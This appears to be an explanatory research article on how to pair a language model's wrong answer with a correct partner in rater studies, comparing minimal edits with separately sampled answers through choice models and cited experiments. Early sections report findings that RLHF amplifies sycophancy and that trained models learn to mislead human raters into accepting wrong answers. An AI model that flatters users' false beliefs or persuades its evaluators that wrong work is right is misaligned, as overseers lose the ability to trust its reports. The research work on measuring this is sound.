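# Edited or Separately Sampled: Building the Correct Partner for a Wrong Answer in Rater Studies

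## Two ways to build a correct partner for a wrong answer

Raters are people who judge the answers of language models. AI companies collect large numbers of these judgments and train models on them. Usually a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, but sometimes raters pick a wrong answer over a correct one. To measure how often this happens, researchers show raters a wrong answer next to a correct one. They can make the correct answer by editing the wrong one as little as possible, or they can have a model answer the question again and keep an answer that is correct.

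### How comparisons train a model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) used to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. First, contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the team trained a model to imitate them. Second, contractors compared that model's outputs, and the team trained a reward model, which gives each answer a score, to predict their choices. Third, the team used reinforcement learning to push the original model toward answers with high scores. The team hired 40 contractors, and the comparison data covered about 33,000 prompts. The method is good at producing answers that raters like, and they preferred those of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

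Nothing in the second and third steps checks an answer against the facts, apart from the raters themselves. Most reward models follow the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. The formula then fits only if the wrong answer scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes an idealized third step in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The odds of the wrong answer against the correct one then grow by a factor of 1.5^β. A model that initially gave the two answers equally often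 would give the wrong one 60% of the time at β = 1 and 88% of the time at β = 5.

Shapira and his coauthors study wrong answers that agree with a false belief the user has expressed. They had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Picking the top-scoring answer from a growing number of samples made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, lists a related problem, a preference for fluent wrong answers, among the common sources of error in preference data.

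### Why the wrong answer needs a partner

Researchers can also show raters one answer at a time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. RLHF barely changed the models' correctness, but on questions that a model got wrong both before and after RLHF, raters accepted more of the wrong answers after it. On the passages, the share they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, or from 46.7% to 70.2% with a different reward model. On the programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

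Raters may approve a wrong answer because they missed the error, or because they saw it and liked the answer anyway for being clear, friendly, or right about everything else. An approval rate alone does not distinguish these reasons. In this study the second is unlikely, since raters were asked to judge correctness and were paid more for correct judgments. People who label preference data are often asked only which answer they prefer. Shapira and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in comparisons, where a rater may favor the answer that agrees with the user because it feels supportive or because the rater shares the user's mistaken belief. They conjecture, but did not test, that the bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers.

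A correct partner is a correct answer to the same question, shown beside the wrong one. It leaves fewer possible reasons for a rater to favor the wrong answer. Raters must choose between the two, so a rater who approves of nearly everything no longer distorts the result. If the partner also matches the wrong answer in clarity, tone and length, a rater who noticed the error has little reason to pick the wrong answer. The closer the match, the better this works. The usual measure is the fooling rate, the share of pairs in which raters prefer the wrong answer to its correct partner.

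### The anthem question

An edited partner is a correct partner that someone makes by changing only what must change in the wrong answer to make it correct. A sampled partner is a correct partner that a model generates separately from the wrong answer. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose the question is who composed the music of the US national anthem, and a model gives this wrong answer:

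> The music of the US national anthem, "The Star-Spangled Banner," is by Francis Scott Key. The words date from September 1814, when British ships bombarded Fort McHenry in Baltimore harbor through the night and the American flag was still flying at dawn. The song spread quickly through newspapers, and Congress made it the official anthem in 1931.

Key wrote the words. The tune is by John Stafford Smith, and the rest of the answer is true. The edited partner therefore needs only a new name:

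> The music of the US national anthem, "The Star-Spangled Banner," is by John Stafford Smith. The words date from September 1814, when British ships bombarded Fort McHenry in Baltimore harbor through the night and the American flag was still flying at dawn. The song spread quickly through newspapers, and Congress made it the official anthem in 1931.

A sampled partner could look like this:

> John Stafford Smith, an English composer, wrote the tune in the eighteenth century for the Anacreontic Society, a London club of amateur musicians. Francis Scott Key, who often gets the credit, wrote only the words, in 1814.

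With the edited partner, the two answers differ in only three words, and a rater who has never heard of Smith will probably pick Key, the more famous name. The sampled partner is a third shorter, leaves out the battle and includes a warning about the mistake in the wrong answer. That warning could persuade a rater who would otherwise have chosen Key. But a rater who knows that Key is wrong might still prefer the wrong answer for the history it includes.

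The edit also introduces an unintended difference. A writer who knew about Smith would be unlikely to go from his name to Baltimore in 1814 without mentioning Key, so the edited partner reads a little oddly. An off-target change is any difference that an edit introduces besides the intended one, such as a change in tone, length or fluency.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, includes an example with an even smaller edit. The correct answer describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement." A public reward model scored the correct answer 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong one 4.66.

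### Constructions in between

Studies and training sets also use pairs that fit neither pattern exactly. The table lists the main constructions, ordered roughly from closest to loosest match in wording.

| Construction | Where the error comes from | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting edit: someone repairs a wrong answer | The model made it while trying to answer well | Almost nothing, if the edit is careful |
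| Corrupting edit: someone spoils a correct answer | The editor planted it | Almost nothing, if the edit is careful |
| Answer written under an instruction to include an error | The model planted it on request | Wording, and perhaps tone |
| Same-model pair: one model, same prompt and settings | The model made it while trying to answer well | Wording and choice of detail, less often style |
| Answers from two different models | The model made it while trying to answer well | Wording, style, often length |
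| Human-written reference against a model's wrong answer | The model made it while trying to answer well | Wording, style, length and kind of author |

Some training data already includes corrective edits. For *RLHF-V* (2023), a project on models that describe images, annotators rewrote only the false segments of each description. The corrected texts averaged 64.4 words, about the length of the anthem answer, with 2.65 corrected segments each. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) describes a similar process, in which annotators highlight passages and each targeted revision yields a new pair. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used edits both to fix answers and to introduce errors when training the image-understanding part of its Llama 3 models. Annotators could correct inaccuracies in the answers they had chosen, and a text-only model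 inserted errors into good answers to produce rejected ones.

The third row covers part of the factuality test in Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), *RewardBench 2*. Some answers came from models answering normally, and others from models told to make subtle factual errors. Two language models judged each answer, and the team kept a label only if both agreed. The instruction does not guarantee that the two answers in a pair have similar wording, because the model may write a whole new answer around the error.

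Same-model pairs keep natural errors and still hold much of the style constant. For the mathematics and programming parts of their benchmark, Liu and colleagues sampled GPT-4o repeatedly on each problem, checked the results automatically, and kept one correct and one incorrect answer. Such pairs exist only for questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, so they had to drop all other problems. An editor, by contrast, can repair a wrong answer to any question with a known answer. Average lengths can match closely in same-model pairs. In *JudgeBench* (2024), a test for automated raters with 350 such pairs, correct answers average 562 tokens (word pieces) and incorrect ones 561.

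Pairing answers from two models gives less of this control. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) includes both kinds of pair, and notes that answers from different models often differ noticeably in phrasing, detail and structure. Liu and colleagues object in particular to pairing a strong model's answer with a weak model's, because a reward model can score well on these pairs by recognizing the strong model's style.

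A human-written reference is the most extreme case of a separately produced partner. *AceMath* (2024) reports that the mathematics part of the first RewardBench paired a person's correct solution with a wrong one from GPT-4. Human solutions are typically shorter and less detailed, and reward models picked them more than 95% of the time. RewardMath, a later test, used a GPT-4 rewrite as the correct solution alongside nine wrong solutions by models, and most reward models chose correctly about 30% of the time or less. Style probably explains part of that gap, but the chance of guessing correctly also fell from one in two to one in ten.

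### The direction of the edit

A correcting edit and a corrupting edit can produce exactly the same two texts, since someone could start from the answer with Smith's name and put in Key's. The difference is how the error arose. The model's error came up naturally, while it was trying to answer well, and a person would be likely to make the same mistake. An editor asked to spoil the correct answer might choose Key, but might as easily choose John Philip Sousa, or leave the composer alone and move the act of Congress to 1913. Over many pairs, correcting edits preserve the mixture of errors that models actually make, while corrupting edits replace it with whatever occurs to the editors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and cautioned that the inserted bugs were "not from the natural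 distribution of model errors."

The direction of the edit also determines which answer contains the flaws introduced by clumsy editing. Correcting a wrong answer puts them in the correct partner, which can raise the fooling rate, while corrupting a correct answer puts them in the wrong answer, which can lower it. Two studies with equally careless editors could therefore err in opposite directions.

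### Contrast sets

The idea of a minimal edit is much older than RLHF. Linguists use the term "minimal pair" for two words that differ in a single sound and in meaning. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known version for test data in language processing. A contrast set is a group of test items that experts make by changing an existing item slightly, usually so that the right label changes. In one example, a true sentence about two chow dogs in a pair of photographs becomes false when the dogs are changed to cats.

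Gardner and his coauthors wanted to close gaps in ordinary test sets. In one dataset of sentence pairs, for instance, the words "sleeping," "tv" and "cat" almost never appear where one sentence follows from the other, so a model can score well by relying on the words alone. This shortcut fails when a small edit changes the label but keeps such accidental features in place. The contrast set of an item x is a sample of items x′ within a small distance of x, typically with a different correct label. The team left the measure of distance to expert judgment. It also introduced contrast consistency, which counts a model as successful only if it gets every item in a set right.

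The team built contrast sets for ten existing datasets, covering tasks such as reading comprehension, movie reviews and grammatical analysis. Researchers who knew the datasets well wrote the edits by hand and kept models out of the process to avoid tailoring the items to one model's weaknesses. For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand edits. Edits for grammatical analysis took about 15 minutes each, partly because few sentences allowed the change and partly because the annotators had to redo the analysis afterward.

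Models at or near the state of the art did worse on every contrast set than on the original test. The drop ranged from 4.6 points, on a task about arguments for and against a claim, to 25.7 points on DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic. The grammatical parser got all the items right in only 17.3% of its sets. On the four datasets where the researchers tested each other, human scores fell by only 0.4 to 6.8 points, though crowd workers might have done worse than these experts. A model that passes a contrast set may still go wrong on nearby items that nobody wrote.

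For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019), crowd workers edited texts until the opposite label applied, for use in both training and testing. Gardner's team took its movie reviews from that dataset. *Exploring Contrast Consistency of Open-Domain Question Answering Systems on Minimally Edited Questions* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) later extended contrast sets to factual questions. In one pair, the first question is who wrote the music for the national anthem and the second is who wrote the lyrics, the two facts confused in the wrong answer above. A question-answering system answered 43% of ordinary test questions correctly but only 20 to 25% of the edited ones.

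Rater studies with edited partners change the contrast-set method in two ways. They keep the question and alter the answer, whereas contrast sets alter the question or the passage. They also show the rater both versions side by side, whereas a model is given the items of a contrast set one at a time. The rater can therefore find the altered words by comparing the versions. In the anthem pair, the rater can see where to look before knowing anything about the tune.

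## What each kind of pair measures

Two studies can show raters the same wrong answers and report very different fooling rates because one uses edited correct partners and the other uses separately sampled ones. A simple model of how raters choose lets us calculate the difference.

### A model of the rater's choice

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 mean an even split, and log-odds of 1 mean a split of 73% to 27%. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds that one answer is preferred to another equal the difference between their scores. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the model to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo, who called the scores "playing strengths," in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. They also describe later versions in which a score depends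 on measurable features of the item.

Suppose that two features of an answer matter. Being correct adds b to its score, and its style adds g times s, where s is a single number for how appealing its length, tone, formatting and level of detail are. When raters see a correct answer beside a wrong one, the model gives

log-odds(correct over wrong) = b + g × Δ

where Δ is the style of the correct answer minus the style of the wrong one. An edited partner sets Δ near zero. A sampled partner leaves Δ at whatever the generating models produce.

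Suppose, as an invented example, that b = 1, g = 1 and Δ = −0.8, so the sampled partners have a less appealing style than the wrong answers. With edited partners, the log-odds are 1 and the fooling rate is 1/(1 + e^1), or 27%. With sampled partners, the same raters and errors give log-odds of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and a fooling rate of 1/(1 + e^0.2), or 45%.

The 27% measures how often raters pick a wrong answer when it differs from the alternative only in correctness. The 45% measures how often they pick a wrong answer over the correct answers that these particular models write. If the sampled partners had the more appealing style (Δ = +0.8), the fooling rate would be 14%, although the raters would be no better at spotting errors. A study of raters' ability to recognize a correct answer therefore needs edited partners. A study that tries to predict the mistakes in a company's preference data needs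 partners sampled from the models whose answers the company's raters compare.

The weight b depends on whether raters notice the error, how much they care about it, and how plausible the wrong claim sounds next to the right one. It can be negative. In the anthem example, Key's greater fame could push the fooling rate with the edited partner above 50%. Editing cannot separate correctness from plausibility, because replacing the wrong name with the right one changes both.

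### Style weights in real votes

Researchers who run comparison websites fit models of this kind to live votes. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each turn the same base model into an assistant, then let people compare the assistants' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Their formula replaces b in the simple model with the difference in strength between the two assistants, and adds weights for length, headers, list items and bold passages. Without these style terms, the assistant NVIDIA built from the same base model led the best of the ten by 1,182 points to 1,161. With them, the two were almost level at 1,095 and 1,094.

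The weight on length rose from 0.17 in the first round of voting to 0.39 in the second, after the agents had trained their models further, while the weight on bold text fell from 0.22 to about zero. The margins of error overlap, but a value of g from one study is a poor guide to the value in another.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes such style terms as a way to answer the question "What would the preference be if everyone has the same style?" Raters answer that question directly when they compare a wrong answer with its edited partner. Editing also holds constant the style features that nobody thought to measure, whereas a statistical adjustment can remove only the measured ones.

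The simple model assumes that effects add up, and there is some evidence for this among style features. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed about 137,000 French-language votes from Compar:IA, a comparison website of the French government. They tested whether formatting features affect each other, for instance whether bold text matters more in an answer that also has headers. None of the ten possible pairs of features had a reliable effect beyond the sum of the two separate effects. They did not test combinations of style and correctness because the votes have no correctness labels.

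Zilinskas and his coauthors also warn that adjusting for length can remove real quality, because a longer answer may be more complete. Edited partners have a similar drawback. They are about as long as the wrong answer and have the same gaps, so raters cannot reward a correct answer for explaining more.

### Comparing three answers

The following design applies the Bradley-Terry model but does not come from a published rater study. Researchers prepare an edited partner and a sampled partner for each wrong answer, then have raters make the three pairwise comparisons. Different raters should judge each comparison, because someone who has seen the wrong answer beside its edited partner already knows where the error is.

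| Comparison | Log-odds in the model | Log-odds in the example | Share who prefer the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited partner against wrong answer | b | 1.0 | 73% |
| Sampled partner against wrong answer | b + g × Δ | 0.2 | 55% |
| Sampled partner against edited partner | g × Δ | −0.8 | 31% |

In the last comparison both answers are correct, so b drops out and only the effect of style remains. In log-odds, the edited partner's advantage over the wrong answer plus the sampled partner's advantage over the edited one should equal the sampled partner's advantage over the wrong answer. In the example, 1 + (−0.8) = 0.2.

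If the model holds, comparing the two correct answers is redundant, since subtracting 1 from 0.2 already gives −0.8. The comparison is still useful because it can reveal that the model does not hold. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, develop a formal test of this kind for any number of items. They prove that choice probabilities fit the model if and only if a certain random process built from them is reversible, meaning that it looks the same run forward and backward. For three answers, this means that multiplying the chances around the loop must give the same product in both directions. In the example, 0.731 × 0.450 × 0.310 and 0.269 × 0.550 × 0.690 both come to 0.102.

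The check needs many votes. With 500 independent votes per comparison, the standard error of the gap between the two sides of the sum is about 0.17, so only a gap of about 0.33 or more would stand out clearly from chance. With 2,000 votes per comparison, a gap of about 0.16 would.

### When the log-odds do not add up

A failure to add up means no single score for each answer can reproduce the raters' choices. Researchers then cannot use the effects of correctness and style measured in one kind of pair to predict the fooling rate in another.

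One possible cause is that correctness counts for more in some pairs than in others. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey of methods for training on preferences, traces circular preferences to different attributes dominating different comparisons. If b is 1.5 in edited pairs, where the altered words stand out, but 1 in sampled pairs, the fooling rate with edited partners is 18%. Adding the style effect of −0.8 to 1.5 predicts log-odds of 0.7 for the sampled partner against the wrong answer, and a fooling rate of 33%. The true figures are still 0.2 and 45%.

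Differences between raters can also break the sum. Suppose half the raters recognize the error and have b = 3, the other half do not and have b = 0, and everyone has g = 1. Each group fits the model perfectly. The pooled votes give log-odds of 0.98 for the edited partner against the wrong answer and −0.8 for the sampled partner against the edited one. Their sum predicts log-odds of 0.18 for the sampled partner against the wrong answer, or a fooling rate of 46%, but the pooled votes give 0.43, or 39%. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that choices between two answers cannot identify hidden groups of this kind, and that researchers need rankings of three or more. Raters could rank all three answers in this design, but the edited partner would then reveal where the error is.

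Pooling questions causes the same problem as pooling raters. If Δ is 0.6 on half the questions and −2.2 on the other half, its average is still −0.8 and every question fits the model. But the pooled votes give 0.13 for the sampled partner against the wrong answer, while the other two comparisons sum to 0.48. Collecting several votes on every pair and fitting a separate score for each answer avoids this problem.

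Automated raters may fail the check more generally. Under the Bradley-Terry model and similar models, raters who prefer A to B and B to C must prefer A to C at least as strongly as the stronger of those two preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that language models' choices broke this rule more often than random noise could explain, for every combination of model and dataset in the study. This finding may not apply to people.

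Checking that the log-odds add up does not detect a flawed edit. Suppose that editing made the edited partner slightly clumsy and lowered its score by 0.3. Its advantage over the wrong answer falls from 1 to 0.7, and the sampled partner's advantage over the edited partner rises from −0.8 to −0.5. The sum is still 0.2, but the fooling rate with edited partners rises from 27% to 33%.

The three comparisons also measure the effect of style only between correct answers. Style might matter more or less between wrong answers, and the sum would hold either way. Testing this requires a fourth text, which an editor can make by putting the same error into the sampled partner.

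### Rewriting twice to cancel off-target changes

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) studied how much an attribute such as length or positive sentiment raises the score a reward model gives an answer. They had GPT-4o rewrite each answer so that it gained or lost the attribute, and told it to change nothing else. It often changed other things anyway. For example, it nearly always corrected typos, whatever attribute it was rewriting. Their paper, *RATE*, introduced a method for removing the effect of these off-target changes.

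Let R(y) be the reward model's score for an answer y, and let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of y in which the attribute is present (w = 1) or absent (w = 0). Let y(w) be the ideal version of y, which has the desired value of the attribute and is otherwise identical. The error from an imperfect rewrite is

ε = R(Re(y, w)) − R(y(w))

Nobody can measure ε directly because the ideal version is not available, so a comparison of the original answer with its rewrite mixes the effect of the attribute with ε.

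RATE has the model rewrite the answer a second time, back to the original value of the attribute, and compares the two rewrites with each other. For answers that lack the attribute, the estimate is the average of

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

For answers that have the attribute, the estimate is the average of R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)). Both texts in each difference have passed through the rewriter, so both have their typos corrected.

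In one of the team's examples, the original is a short answer about the history of first-person shooter games, written without capital letters. It scored 0.117. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.155, and GPT-4o's shortened rewrite of that version scored 0.147. The estimated effect of length is 0.038 points when the original is compared with the longer version, but 0.007 when the two rewrites are compared. This suggests that most of the gain came from the tidier writing.

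The team proves that the estimates are correct on average under two assumptions. The first is that off-target changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, GPT-4o must be as likely to correct typos when it adds the attribute as when it removes it. The second is that off-target changes add the same amount to the score whether or not the attribute is present. The simple choice model makes the same kind of assumption by giving correctness and style separate terms.

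Reber and colleagues tested the method on a case where they knew the right answer. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, though starting with a vowel should not affect a review's score. One review with typos scored −7.6, its rewrite with a consonant at the start scored −5.6, and a second rewrite, with the vowel restored, also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the vowel lowers the score by two points, while RATE, which compares the two rewrites, estimates no effect. Over the whole dataset, single rewrites and a comparison of the two groups' average scores both showed an apparent penalty for vowels that grew with the number of typos, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

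When the team then applied RATE to public reward models, they found much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than simple comparisons of averages had suggested, and a larger effect of sentiment. They conclude that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may result mostly from how people had measured it.

RATE has not been tried on correctness, but adapting it is straightforward. An editor corrects the wrong answer and then puts the original error back, and raters compare the two edited texts. This matters most when a language model does the editing, because a model, unlike a clumsy human editor, may also tidy the rest of the text, which improves the correct partner and lowers the fooling rate. The editor has to restore the original error rather than invent a new one, because the study is meant to test natural errors.

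Some off-target changes would remain, because correcting an answer and spoiling it have different side effects. For example, the edited anthem answer reads a little oddly, but restoring Key's name fixes that, so the oddity does not cancel out.

Reber's team also distinguishes the effect of adding an attribute to answers that lack it from the effect of removing it from answers that have it, and finds that the two can differ substantially. For correctness, correcting edits measure the first effect and corrupting edits measure the second. A study of how often models' own errors fool raters needs the effect of correcting edits.

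Researchers can also check edits one at a time. *RewardExplainer* (2026), a method for explaining what reward models respond to, uses two automated raters to grade each rewrite from 1 to 10 on whether it makes the intended change and leaves the rest of the answer unchanged. Reber and colleagues judged their own rewrites by reading them, and acknowledged that this was subjective. They also found texts for which no sensible rewrite existed. For example, when GPT-4o had to add sentiment to a neutral question about folding clothes, it produced the phrase "annoyingly the same size."

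### Errors with no small correction

Some wrong answers have no good edited partner, because the error runs through the whole argument. Suppose the question is what an $80 coat costs after a 25% price cut followed by a 25% increase, and a model answers:

> The coat starts at $80. A 25% cut and a 25% increase are equal and opposite, so they cancel out. The final price is therefore $80.

The correct price is $75. Changing only the conclusion gives:

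> The coat starts at $80. A 25% cut and a 25% increase are equal and opposite, so they cancel out. The final price is therefore $75.

This text has the right answer at the end of an argument for a different one. Raters who can't do the arithmetic may reject it for contradicting itself, and their votes will then count as evidence that the wrong answer fooled them. A coherent correction has to replace the reasoning too:

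> The coat starts at $80. A 25% cut takes off $20 and leaves $60. A 25% increase on $60 adds $15, so the final price is $75.

Only the first sentence is unchanged. The new text is also more specific, with each step worked out, and raters might like it better for that reason alone. Δ is no longer near zero, and the edited partner is now much like a sampled one.

Answers that are wrong because they leave something out raise a similar problem. If medical advice omits a dangerous drug interaction, correcting it means adding a sentence or more, so the correct answer has to be longer.

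Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, point out that even a fluent writer often cannot change one property of a text and keep the rest, as when turning a book review into a restaurant review. They also note that it can be unclear how much of the text should change. Someone converting a text from American to British English should replace "colors" with "colours," but it is less obvious whether "congress" should become "parliament."

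*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which describes a way of training reward models on rewritten answers, defines the ideal rewrite as one that changes one attribute and everything that attribute affects. Under that definition, the ideal correct partner for the anthem answer would probably name Key as the author of the words. An edit that changes as few words as possible would leave Key out. The paper calls ideal rewrites intractable and uses language models to approximate them instead.

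Researchers who use edited partners can either drop errors that a small edit can't correct or accept larger edits. If they drop these errors, the fooling rate covers wrong names, dates and numbers but leaves out mistaken arguments, which may be harder for raters to catch. If they keep them, they should report how much of each answer the editor changed.

### Questions that a model gets both right and wrong

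Same-model pairs have a different gap in coverage, because many questions never produce both a correct and a wrong answer. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) reports how many questions produced both when four models answered every question eight times. Lu needed one correct and one wrong answer to each question to study whether signals inside a language model track the correctness of its answers or only its own opinion of them.

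| Model | Math questions with both kinds of answer (of 5,549) | Film questions with both kinds of answer (of 17,856) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2,703 (49%) | 1,101 (6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,394 (61%) | 3,682 (21%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2,605 (47%) | 1,766 (10%) |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1,584 (29%) | 1,093 (6%) |

The film questions asked which actor played a given role. The math percentages would probably be lower if Lu had not filtered the problems first. Lu started with 16,700 and removed those that a small model solved on all eight attempts and those that drew the longest responses.

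A question qualifies if eight attempts include both a correct and a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p on each attempt, the chance of this is 1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8. This is over 99% at p = 0.5 and 57% at p = 0.1 or p = 0.9, but only 8% at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99. Taking 100 samples would raise the 8% to 63% and would use much more compute. Same-model pairs therefore come mostly from questions the model answers inconsistently, and results from them hold only for those questions. Lu cautions that the selected questions do not show how common such cases are in a model's ordinary output.

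The missing questions include those the model almost always gets wrong. Some of these errors are misconceptions the model learned from people, and raters may share them. If a model always names Key as the composer, sampling it will never produce a correct partner, so the study will leave out a question that is especially likely to fool raters.

Lu's automatic math check reads only the final number, so an answer with faulty reasoning can count as correct. A rater who notices the bad reasoning and chooses the other answer would be recorded as fooled.

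The three-way design uses both partners for every wrong answer. If the sampled partner comes from the same model, the design therefore covers only errors that have a small correction, on questions the model sometimes gets right. Taking the sampled partner from a stronger model would bring back many of the questions the first model always gets wrong, but Δ would then include the difference in style between the two models.

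## How likeness between two answers affects choice

The answers in an edited pair share nearly all their words, while those in a sampled pair may share few. The simple choice model has no term for this overlap, so it treats an edited pair like any other pair whose answers have the same style. Research on choice suggests that likeness has its own effect, usually making the better option easier to pick.

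### Similar options are easier to compare

*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2024) studies models in which the likeness of two options affects choice. One example is an experiment that Amos Tversky and Edward Russo published in 1969. Prison inmates in Michigan looked at pairs of rectangles and tried to pick the one with the larger area. Two of the rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, and when inmates compared them, they chose each half the time. A third was slightly larger than both and close in shape to one of them. Inmates correctly picked it 85% of the time against the rectangle with the similar shape, but only 67% against the other.

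The Bradley-Terry formula cannot produce this result. It gives the same score to two rectangles that split the votes evenly, so the third should beat both equally often, but the log-odds were 1.73 in one case and 0.71 in the other.

An example credited to the statistician Leonard Savage illustrates the same point with tastes. A child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The child still cannot decide if the bicycle has a bell, but would immediately choose that bicycle over an otherwise identical one without a bell.

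Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Similarity and Comparison Complexity*, add that a comparison gets easier as one option comes closer to being at least as good as the other in every respect. A carefully edited partner fits this description, since it differs from the wrong answer only where it corrects the error. In experiments where people chose between two options, the paper's measures predicted their errors and inconsistency. The theory covers options such as lotteries and delayed payments, whose features are much easier to list than those of a text.

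### Dividing by a distance

In a moderate utility model, the chance of choosing option i over option j is

P(i over j) = F((u(i) − u(j)) / d(i, j))

Here u is an option's value, and d is a distance that grows as the options become less alike. F turns the ratio into a probability, which is 50% when the values are equal. If F is the logistic function and all distances are 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

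In the earlier example with equal styles, the correct answer is worth 1 more than the wrong one. At distance 1, the fooling rate is still 27%. At distance 2, it is 1/(1 + e^0.5), or 38%, although the raters value correctness just as much. The table gives the same calculation for that example with unequal styles and for a case like the anthem question, where the wrong answer sounds more plausible.

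| Value of the correct answer minus value of the wrong one | Fooling rate at distance 1 | Fooling rate at distance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal style) | 27% | 38% |
| 0.2 (wrong answer has the better style) | 45% | 48% |
| 1.8 (correct answer has the better style) | 14% | 29% |
| −1 (wrong answer sounds more plausible) | 73% | 62% |

The more two answers differ, the closer the rate at which raters choose the correct one moves to 50%. The answers in an edited pair are more alike than those in a sampled pair. Edited pairs therefore make raters look better at catching errors they tend to catch, and worse at catching errors that tend to fool them, than sampled pairs whose two answers are equally good in style.

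Shared errors are one possible reason that likeness affects choice. In one of the models that He and Natenzon cover, a person's impression of each option is its value plus a random error, and the distance between two options is the standard deviation of the difference between their errors. Raters who read the same sentence in both answers will probably misjudge it the same way each time, so those errors cancel in the comparison. If the two errors have the same standard deviation, a correlation of 0.75 between them halves the distance compared with no correlation.

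Likeness also keeps the log-odds from adding up in the three-way design. Suppose the edited partner is at distance 1 from the wrong answer, the sampled partner is at distance 2 from both, and the other values are those of the earlier example. The log-odds are then 1 for the edited partner over the wrong answer, −0.4 for the sampled partner over the edited one, and 0.1 for the sampled partner over the wrong answer. If the log-odds were additive, the third would equal the sum of the first two, which is 0.6.

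He and Natenzon prove that their formula fits a set of choices if and only if the choices are moderately transitive. For example, if people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, they must prefer A to C more than 60% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, that last figure must be more than 80%. This condition makes the formula testable, but nobody has used the formula to measure the distance between two model answers.

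### Differences that line up

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of difference between options. An alignable difference is one between corresponding parts, such as "Francis Scott Key" in one anthem answer and "John Stafford Smith" in the other. A nonalignable difference is a part of one option with no counterpart in the other, such as the bombardment of Fort McHenry, which the sampled partner leaves out. Arthur Markman and Douglas Medin found in 1995 that people give alignable differences more weight when they choose. Medin, Goldstone and Markman (1995) draw a broader parallel between judging how similar two things are and choosing between them.

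An edit that replaces a name creates only one difference, and that difference is alignable. The sampled partner contains the same difference, but the battle and the warning about Key draw some of the rater's attention away from it. The advantage of edited pairs probably shrinks when the error is an omission. If the wrong answer leaves out a dangerous drug interaction, the sentence added to the edited partner has no counterpart in the wrong answer, and raters may give it too little weight even though it is the only difference.

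### Side by side or one at a time

Seeing two options together can also reverse a preference. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, those shown the smaller dictionary offered more, though that difference was not statistically significant on its own.

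Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see 20,000, whereas anyone can judge a torn cover. He used this idea to predict a second reversal. Students playing employers who saw two candidates offered more to the programmer who had written 70 programs and had mediocre grades than to the one who had written 10 and had excellent grades. Among students who saw only one candidate, those who saw the one with excellent grades offered more. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein later reviewed many studies with such reversals and explained them the same way.

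For a rater without special knowledge, correctness is hard to judge alone, like the number of entries in a dictionary, while fluency is easy to judge, like the cover. Raters who see one answer at a time, as in the study by Wen and colleagues, have nothing to compare a false claim with. But comparing answers is less informative than comparing dictionaries. Anyone can see that 20,000 entries is more than 10,000, while seeing Key beside Smith shows only that one answer must be wrong. Joint evaluation helps a rater who can then recall or look up the right name.

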